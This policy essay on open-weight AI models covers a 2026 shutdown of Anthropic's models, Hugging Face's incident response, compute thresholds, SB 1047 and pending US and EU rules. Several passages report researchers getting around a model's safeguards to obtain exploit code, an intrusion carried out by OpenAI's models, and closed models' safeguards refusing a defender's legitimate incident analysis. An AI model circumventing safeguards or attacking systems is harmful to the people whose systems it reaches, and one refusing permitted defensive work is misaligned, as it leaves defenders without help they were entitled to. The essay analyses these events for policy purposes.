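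Nobody has measured k for lawsuits or elections. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", but he is talking about sales, since customers want the most advanced model. Tech Policy Press suggests that the country whose technology spreads most widely may shape the future of AI, so a popular model some months behind the frontier could bring its maker more influence than a better one that few people use. That influence would help Beijing and Moonshot more than the people who download the model.

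Limited openness only governs which weights are published, so it has no effect on what companies do with models they keep to themselves. Zuckerberg considers such private models the most dangerous scenario, because no other system could check the strongest one. The forum thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* similarly describes AI systems that seize power from inside influential institutions as a greater concern than open-weight models that spread across the internet by themselves.

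### The June shutdown of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12, the company received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

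Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover, as well as the vetted defenders.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

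Public access returned on July 1, after 19 days. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming more often.

The users had done nothing wrong, and they lost the model because of a dispute between its owner and a government. An open-weight model would have kept working for anyone who had a copy. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the shutdown as evidence that American models are unreliable.

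Open-weight models were useful here mainly as insurance. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, so most customers could carry on with a somewhat weaker closed model. If the government had restricted those as well, a downloaded open-weight model would have mattered much more.

People who worry about some groups holding more power than others may find the way access returned more troubling than the shutdown. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, while other vetted partners at home and abroad had to wait. Officials were deciding who could use the strongest model for security work, and no open-weight model of the time could have replaced it. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

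The Next Web argues that Anthropic in June and the industry letter in July made much the same objection, that a restriction takes a capability away from people who follow the rules while others can still get it elsewhere. About 100 security leaders had complained at the time that the order took the best models away from defenders. The article also offers a fair reply on Anthropic's behalf, that the company had asked to keep selling a model it controlled and had never asked to publish the weights.

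Anthropic proposes a legal process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This would make another sudden shutdown on thin evidence less likely. But it would also make permanent the government's power to shut down models, so it would do more to reassure people who fear arbitrary decisions than people who think nobody should have that power.

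### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The attack on Hugging Face in July began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The attackers stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published before it knew that the attackers were OpenAI's models, explains how the company used AI to respond.

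Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to work out what had happened, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys. It first tried leading closed models, but its requests included large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

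A second benefit of using a local model was that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had also detected the attack. Hugging Face credits a language model with helping to spot it but does not name that model, and mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the analysis afterwards.

GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log after the attack, although the attackers were stronger models: GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released and described as "even more capable". This task is closer to the tenant's problem than to the trial, because the defender needs a correct answer and the attacker's capability hardly affects that answer. Driving out an intruder that adapts as fast as the defender would be more like the trial, and a weaker model might lose.

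The case is also good evidence for conditional openness in particular. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models from February, so a threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would have left it available. A much lower threshold might have denied the defenders access to it.

Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. A closed model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders would have solved the refusal problem, but the credentials would still have gone to an outside company. Vetted defenders can also lose their access overnight, as the June shutdown had just shown.

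David Sacks argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mowshowitz replied that it is hard to build a filter that stops only bad requests, and that one that must catch them all will block some good ones. Still, Sacks's point has some force where an open-weight model already gives attackers the same help. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its draft scale for rating ways around safeguards, which gives a low score for capability gain if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing. Open-weight models can therefore lead to looser rules on closed ones, which benefits people who never download weights.

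### What open models do to the frontier companies' income

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on July 17 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending. In the post, which onusoz (2026) reproduces, he expressed surprise that people who want faster AI progress are so enthusiastic about these models.

Lambert agrees with the economics. He says cheaper competition could reduce the profits that closed companies can put into their next models, and could also lead investors to expect lower long-run profits, so the companies would raise less money. But he calls the result "a net good for society", because it would give people more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring and leave control less concentrated in a few companies. He does not expect the effect to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among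 the world's most valuable companies.

Open weights may not slow frontier development at all. Mowshowitz accepts that they reduce the rewards for innovation, but notes that they also let people build on each other's work, which he believes was important historically. Tunguz thinks competition usually speeds up innovation, and cites OpenAI halving its running costs as an example.

None of them measured the effect on investment. The best available figures are about sales, and they suggest that it was still small in the summer of 2026. Wing's *Kimi*, by a venture capital firm, reports that open-weight models handled 29 per cent of the tokens passing through Vercel, a service that connects software to many models, but received less than 4 per cent of the spending. Anthropic handled 32 per cent of the tokens and received 61 per cent of the spending. Its customers were therefore paying at least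 14 times as much per token, on average, as users of open-weight models:

(61 / 32) ÷ (4 / 29) ≈ 14

The two groups were probably doing different work, so this does not mean that Anthropic charged 14 times as much for the same thing. It still suggests that customers saw a large difference in value, which by the price formula above lets closed companies charge a lot. However, the open-weight share of tokens had nearly tripled in two months, and Wing expects spending to shift the same way unless customers stay with closed models for the tools built around them.

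A fixed dangerous-capability threshold would weaken whatever effect open-weight models have in limiting frontier companies' profits. As closed models improved, they would become more valuable relative to the open models still allowed, and the companies could charge more for difficult work. The open-weight models closest to the frontier would limit those profits most, but they are also the first that a threshold would forbid.

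Ball fears that open-weight models would move power to the state. He argues that if nobody can earn money from training a frontier model, the government will end up paying for it, which he calls "full AI communism". He says that while he worked in the White House, supporters of open models asked him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Lambert disagrees with the comparison to communism. Mowshowitz points out that companies sometimes pay for open software, as Google does with Android, but he doubts that such funding would cover the present cost of frontier AI. Whoever pays will have a large say in what gets built, even if everyone can download the result.

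### Other routes to independence

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many AI safety advocates read, describes the choice as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Yeomen were farmers who owned their land. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August, he writes that only an open-weight AI can truly be its user's property. He adds that other ways to stay free in a world with very powerful AI exist but are "fewer and harder", though he does not list them.

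*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) proposes one option, a public research commons that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. This would let people outside the companies work at the frontier. But it would need the kind of money that worries Ball, and it would give ordinary users little direct control.

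Zuckerberg proposes to offer everyone a very capable personal agent, free or at low cost, with a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do. He also promises some open-weight releases and opposes restrictions on other companies' open models. But in July 2025 he warned that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025), and the company later kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed.

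If everyone rents the same AI lawyer from Meta, two neighbours in a dispute are on equal terms, but someone suing Meta is not on equal terms with the company. A private mode would protect that person's documents, but Meta could still withdraw or change the service, and a government could order it to. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this problem by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, because he does not think he should decide alone. Even he does not want everyone to have equal access, since he wants governments to receive early versions of new models so that the people who defend society stay ahead of those who attack it.

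Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. Distributing a model widely does not make it controllable, and OpenAI's agents had recently shown that control is a practical problem.

Open weights could also lead to more state power if they cause a disaster. Alexander expects the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything" as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack kills two people. In July, as open-weight models approached the level of Mythos, Mowshowitz warned that "actions and restrictions are coming".

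A government that banned a model after people had downloaded it would have to find out who was still running it, for instance by registering powerful chips, inspecting private data centres or monitoring downloads. Watching a few companies that hold closed models is much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns suitable hardware. On this argument, withholding the few dangerous models protects the freedom of people who use the others.

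But closed models also involve surveillance. Anthropic, which says Fable has hundreds of millions of users, monitors how people use the model and keeps their data. People who dislike this can switch to a weaker open-weight model, unless the government has reacted to a dangerous release by restricting harmless models too.

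## Why open-source advocates expect the line to move

Open-source advocates who fear restrictions on harmless models can point to past proposals. Since 2019, people worried about AI have repeatedly suggested limits that would now cover models small enough to run on a laptop. Most of them also said they did not want to hinder ordinary open-source work.

### Limits that ordinary models have passed

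In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions, and in November it published the full model, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

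By 2023 safety organisations were proposing laws. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, suggested special rules for any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train, had about 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, which put it above the first threshold. Critics said no open-weight developer could comply with the rules.

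A separate lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy, wanted government licensing to start at the same score of 70 per cent. When it launched that year, it explained on a forum that Llama 2 scored 68.9 per cent, and that the group saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead. The group accepted that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but it wanted the government to be able to refuse a licence well before that point. It promised to exempt open models that were already out, but it also wanted to be able to stop the best open model from getting better. Commenters pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent.

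The group had claimed that its plan would not affect the vast majority of AI developers. Critics replied that another criterion, training on more than a trillion tokens, covered nearly every language model from the previous six months. The group dropped that criterion and reworded the claim. Some readers praised the group for listening, while others concluded that it had not checked whom its proposal would affect.

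In February 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI delivered *Defense in Depth*, a report commissioned by the US State Department. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a new agency to license AI development. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they also wanted the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violators.

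Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) describes the report's four tiers of AI models. Tier 2 started at 10²³ training operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴, and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. Tier 4 was for models considered too risky for anyone to develop, and it included GPT-4. Five months later, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, replied that the numbers were only examples of how to calculate a threshold, because any specific figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway. The correction would not have reassured an open-source developer much, since it meant an agency would choose the real numbers later.

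The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) followed in April. Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*. A developer training a model with at least 10²⁴ operations would have had to register its plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any of several benchmarks, the developer would have had to stop training and apply for permits. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of open release fairly. But Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for a deployment permit, such as whether the model could be traced and shut down, and thought an open-weight model would fail five. He supported much of the bill but thought 10²⁴ was too low.

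Some later proposals kept the limit that low. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The treaty would have restricted closed companies far more than open-weight developers, and it was not aimed at open weights.

| Proposal | Limit | An open-weight model above it |
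|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion parameters, held back for nine months | gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10²³ operations, among other criteria | Llama 2, with 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | 70 per cent on MMLU, among other criteria | gpt-oss-20b, with about 85 per cent |
| Gladstone's examples, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations for the forbidden tier | Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
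| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 10²⁴ operations for monthly tests | Qwen3-8B, with about 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 10²⁴ operations | Qwen3-8B, with about 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

Both gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B run on a good laptop. A fixed compute limit covers more and more ordinary models because developers train even small ones on more data than before. Some people also want to lower the limit over time. One commenter on the Center for AI Policy's launch suggested halving it every year to make up for better training methods. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ would fall to 1.25 × 10²³, about a seventh of the compute used to train Llama 2.

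### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the bill that open-source advocates bring up most often, set a much higher limit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in California in February 2024, and it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The first version also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024, which would eventually have included much cheaper models. Legislators removed that clause and added a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million.

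Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

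No open-weight model of the time exceeded the limit. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 38 per cent of the computing power set as the limit, and would have cost about $62 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Critics of California's SB 1047 worried about who could change its thresholds. An early version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government. In his letter *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng complained that this unelected body could "arbitrarily change the computation threshold" for fine-tuned models. He expected lobbyists to push for rules that open-source teams without revenue could not afford to follow.

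In the final version, a state agency could change the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum, which was written into the law. Even if the agency had lowered the compute thresholds, the law would not have covered models that cost less than that to train.

Wiener accepted several other amendments that helped open-source developers. The duty to shut a model down would apply only to copies that the developer controlled. Someone who fine-tuned another company's model would become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million. In August legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalties for lying to it, limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, and changed the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then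 wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed the bill.

The amendments did not satisfy most open-source organisations. In a letter to Wiener that August, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the bill's aims but still wanted changes to avoid harming open source. In another letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng argued that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

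Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI made a related proposal in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), that laws should cover only deployment (running a model in a product or service) and never the release of weights. He argued that a law on release would fall mostly on open-source developers, because large companies such as OpenAI deploy their best models without releasing them. His rule would be easy to follow, but it would do little about a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them in private.

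Supporters replied that the $100 million minimum exempted startups and universities, and that the law required developers to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety. They also noted that the largest companies had already promised to do similar tests voluntarily.

The legislature passed the bill on August 29, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Supporters had offered that limit as protection for small developers. A bill that followed his reasoning might have covered more open-weight models.

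The argument resumed in July 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that SB 1047 "would not have meaningfully restricted open models", and that its opponents treat it as an original sin they blame all safety advocates for. Dean Ball said people were repeating the rhetoric of 2024 even though many of the risks the bill was meant to address were now real.

Mowshowitz is right about the models of 2024. But the developer's duty of care under the bill also covered modified versions of its model. If a model had cost more than $100 million to train and could help cause mass casualties once someone removed its refusals, the developer probably could not have published the weights. The bill would have put the conditional position into law. It would not have affected open-weight models at first, but it would have greatly affected the strongest ones later. Whether people call this a ban depends on which of these models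 they have in mind.

Mowshowitz saw the same pattern in reactions to the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill. The first analysis he read found that the bill would not kill open source, but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. He replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also promise that anyone may publish any open-weight model whatever happens. His logic is sound, but it also confirms the critics' suspicion that any law that dealt with those risks could one day be used against open-weight models.

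### Limits that safety advocates have raised

Some of the same people later raised their limits. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new bill that exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. That is roughly 300 to 600 times the estimated cost of training Llama 2, which fell just below the group's first limit.

Mowshowitz already wanted higher limits than Gladstone's in 2024, when he thought a rule against publishing weights should start no lower than 10²⁵ operations, and more likely at 10²⁶. In July 2026 he conceded that the minimum dangerous level "has proven higher than I expected".

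Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he was among those who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. The critics imagined that advanced AI would be a clever algorithm, so anyone who had it could improve it and become a frontier developer. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot easily build a better one. For this reason, he is now neutral about open weights, although he doubts that they can last.

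Politicians have also become less willing to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was calling for licences in 2023, and that the US government has since opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. No government appears to have banned models for exceeding any of the limits in the table, but the EU uses two of the same figures, 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, to help decide which duties a developer has.

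### Honest updating or unreliable warnings

People should change their minds when a model they feared turns out to be harmless. But if forecasters are unbiased, they should be about as likely to revise their estimates down as up:

expected next estimate = current estimate

All the revisions described above were upward. If estimates keep rising, a reader can expect the next one to be higher too and should treat the current one as too low. The revisions come from only a few people, who influenced one another, but they suggest that safety advocates tended to expect danger too early.

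How much this counts against a warning depends on how confident it was. Suppose someone gave each of five generations of models a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and all five were harmless. If those estimates were right, the chance of this happening was:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

The person's estimates could easily have been right each time. If they had been 50 per cent, the chance of this outcome would have been only 3 per cent, and the person should admit to having been badly wrong. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, called on the government in 2023 to stop the release of Llama 2. He thought it was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. There appears to be no documented harm on that scale, so this prediction looks wrong. OpenAI described its caution about GPT-2 as an experiment, and that caution holds up better.

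The Center for AI Policy deliberately set its first limit below the level it considered dangerous, because nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit was not a prediction that every model above it would be dangerous, so the harmlessness of models that score 70 per cent does not refute that reasoning. But a developer who needs a licence for a harmless model faces the same costs whether the regulator thinks the model is dangerous or is only being careful.

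The newest evidence supports the people who gave the warnings, at least on hacking, where OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. They may have correctly predicted where AI was heading but misjudged the timing, which matters a great deal to a regulator. A limit of 10²³ operations in 2023 would have held back Llama 2 and most of the research done with its successors, while preventing little harm. The record gives good reason to distrust limits based on a guess about how much computing power is dangerous, but less reason to distrust tests of what a finished model can do.

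### Why the promise is hard to believe

An open-source developer might think safety advocates are sincere and still not rely on what they say about today's models, because the advocates do not control future rules. Legislators amend bills, agencies interpret them, and later governments change them. Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, considers this the best argument against it. In his review of the Gladstone report, he writes that governments distort carefully designed rules and later expand them in ways their supporters never wanted.

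The people making the promise will also have different interests later. While open-weight models are weak, a safety advocate gives up nothing by supporting them and may win allies. Once the models approach the threshold, the advocate has good reason to interpret ambiguous test results strictly, and a closed company with a say in the decision would gain customers from a strict interpretation. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: everyone can foresee that the people who sensibly make a promise now may later have good reason to break it.

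The doubt matters even if nobody ever breaks the promise. If a developer thinks there is a chance q each year that the government will end the permission, the permission will last on average about:

1 / q years

If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the threshold will be lowered, the average wait is ten years, which is long enough to build a business on. At 50 per cent, the average wait is two years, and many investors would stay away even though the models are still legal. A company deciding whether to build on open-weight models may therefore care less about where the threshold is now than about how easily someone could lower it.

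Making the threshold hard to change also has a drawback for open-source developers, because regulators may then set it lower to begin with. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of the Gladstone report thought that regulators would never manage to lower a compute threshold once it was in place, and so should set it very low from the start, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *RTFB* that rules that leave no room for judgement have to be stricter, because they must also work against companies that look for loopholes. But he worries that officials with discretion could favour insiders or refuse a permit to someone they dislike.

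LawAI, a legal research organisation, prefers thresholds that can change, with periodic reviews and a designated body that has the expertise to update them. Open-source developers would then have to trust that body, and could reasonably ask for reviews that can loosen thresholds as well as tighten them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill directed officials to check every year whether the thresholds for high-concern models were adequate, and to fix them if not. Mowshowitz objected that officials should also have to check whether the thresholds were still necessary, because otherwise the reviews would tend only to tighten the rules.

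### What would make it believable

The promise would be easier to believe if the criteria were public and difficult to change. SB 1047 partly did this with its $100 million minimum, and California's later law, SB 53, went further. *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) explains that amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department would recommend changes each year, and the legislature would have to vote on them. Among safety advocates, Amodei has not defined "sufficiently capable" as of 2026. The large companies publish their thresholds in words but revise them when they choose, and OpenAI has not published the scores it uses for biology.

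Safety advocates most often offer independent testing as the remedy. Amodei wants mandatory tests, Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop the standards, and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill relied on independent auditors. Even Brooks would accept outside evaluations before release. But a test gives an open-source developer little protection if a regulator can still refuse permission to publish a model that has passed.

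A model that fails also needs a way to be released later. Brooks describes the edge of the usual exemptions as a "regulatory cliff", with "no clear path to compliance" for developers beyond it. *Thoughts on open source AI* offers such a path by allowing release once society's defences are ready, but it has question marks in place of the name of the body that would certify them. It also notes that the companies responsible for those defences could delay forever, and suggests that the government fine them for delaying. According to TIME, the agency proposed in the Gladstone report could permit more powerful models once there was enough evidence of safety, or lower the threshold if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

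The last remedy is to make breaking the promise expensive. A law could require the government to compensate a developer if it blocks a model that met the published criteria, or could give that developer a safe harbour from liability. Compensation would discourage a government from blocking a model just to look tough or help a favoured company, but would not stop it from blocking one it had found to be dangerous.

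Safety advocates have offered compensation mainly for emergencies. The Gladstone report proposed letting companies sue for their losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified, and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill included compensation for innocent parties. Neither Amodei nor Özcan and colleagues appear to have proposed anything similar for an open-weight developer who meets criteria that later change. Such a promise would commit a safety advocate to little if the threshold stayed where it was, so offering it would be good evidence that the advocate expects it to stay there.

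## How laws and official rules treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already relaxes some rules for open-source models that meet certain conditions. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of their training data.

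The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

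None of these duties forbids publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but some are hard to apply to open releases. A developer cannot easily report incidents involving copies it cannot see. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this would only stop further official downloads. The legislators explain in the Act's preamble that early notice is especially valuable for models intended for open release, because compliance is harder to secure afterwards.

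The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's licence, with its special terms for large hosting companies, would probably not qualify. Moonshot would then have some extra paperwork, but this has little to do with catastrophic risk, which the Act addresses through the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

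A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, contains another concession. Signatories must protect the weights of systemic-risk models from theft until they publish or delete the weights, unless the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is a marginal-risk test with a moving baseline, since each stronger open release exempts more closed models.

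The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change these dates. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

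### The American exemption of August 2026

In August, the US government settled on a voluntary review of AI models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous people familiar with the policy, who said the review would look for cybersecurity risks in the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Neither report mentions a capability level at which the exemption would end.

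For most models, this gives the same result as a danger threshold. Under both, weak open-weight models avoid extra scrutiny and the strongest closed models receive it. The results differ for highly capable open-weight models, which the threshold is meant to cover.

Testing before release is also worth more for open weights, because a developer can correct a closed model later. Suppose a model has a flaw that causes the same amount of harm every month. If the model is closed and its developer would take a month to notice the flaw and withdraw the model, finding the flaw before release prevents one month of harm. If the weights are public and defences would take two years to arrive, finding it prevents two years of harm.

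There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open-weight models did not yet match the best American closed ones. If every open-weight model trails a closed model that the government has already examined, officials learn about each new danger some months before anyone can download a model that poses it. But this argument depends on open-weight models being weaker, so a rule could exempt only those less capable than a model already reviewed. An exemption based on how a model is released would still apply if an open-weight developer took the lead.

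It is unclear whether the exemption survived the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Officials appear to have announced nothing either way, and because the August framework was not public, they could have changed it without an announcement.

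The accord's first deadlines concern companies more than individual models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so an auditor could examine how Meta decides a model is safe to release even if no outsider tests the model itself.

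### Four bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower but matters a great deal for open weights.

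| Bill | Models it covers | Main requirement | Could an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, those above 10²⁶ training operations, with stricter duties for developers that earn or spend more | Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Get approval before release | Only if approval does not depend on control after release |
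| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Pass government tests and meet government standards | It depends on the standards and on liability for altered copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | "The most powerful AI systems" | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system | Not for downloaded copies, if the duty extends to them |

The FRONTIER Act is the easiest for an open-weight developer to comply with. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, large developers would have had to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their weights, respond to incidents and decide on deployment. An open-weight developer could do all of this, although protecting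 the weights would serve no purpose once they were released.

Critics had complained that the regulator could move the bill's thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the responsible official as able to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. A developer below the thresholds in July would have had no reason to fear that an agency would lower them, though Congress still could. This is close to what open-source advocates asked for during the fight over California's SB 1047.

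*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the definition Seger and colleagues cited in 2023. Its threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the earlier definition started at tens of thousands of deaths. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Under the lower threshold, officials could have found grounds to use that power against an open-weight model well before it could help anyone start a pandemic.

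Much would depend on whether publishing weights counts as deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that an earlier bill, from 2025, expressly counted open-source release as deployment and would have prohibited deployment by any developer that did not take part in a federal testing programme. The energy secretary could have proposed a new definition of the models covered, but only Congress could have approved it. That bill was stricter about release than July's FRONTIER Act and just as strict about who could extend the rules to more models.

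### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

Whether an open-weight model can be approved depends on what officials assess. If they assess only how dangerous the model is once users have removed its safeguards, a developer with results like OpenAI's for gpt-oss could pass. If they also require the developer to be able to monitor the model and switch it off, no open-weight model could pass. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had this problem.

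Even a neutral licensing system would probably treat open-weight developers more strictly. An official can approve a closed model provisionally and withdraw the approval if new evidence appears. Approval of an open release is final, so a careful official will want more evidence before granting it, and an official who fears blame will want even more. Legislators could limit this by setting a deadline for decisions and publishing the standard for approval.

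### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open release

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

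The bill targets frontier models, so it would not end open-weight release altogether. Most of the models people download today would be outside it, provided that the definition of "frontier" stays near the top of the market. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes". That is sensible for safety, but for open-source developers it means the law could come to cover more models as well as fewer.

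The claim is more plausible for the strongest open-weight models, partly because of the standards. As with approval under the MONITOR Act, a standard that required control after release would rule out all of them. The government would set the standards after the bill had passed, so a developer could not tell from the law whether they would require such control.

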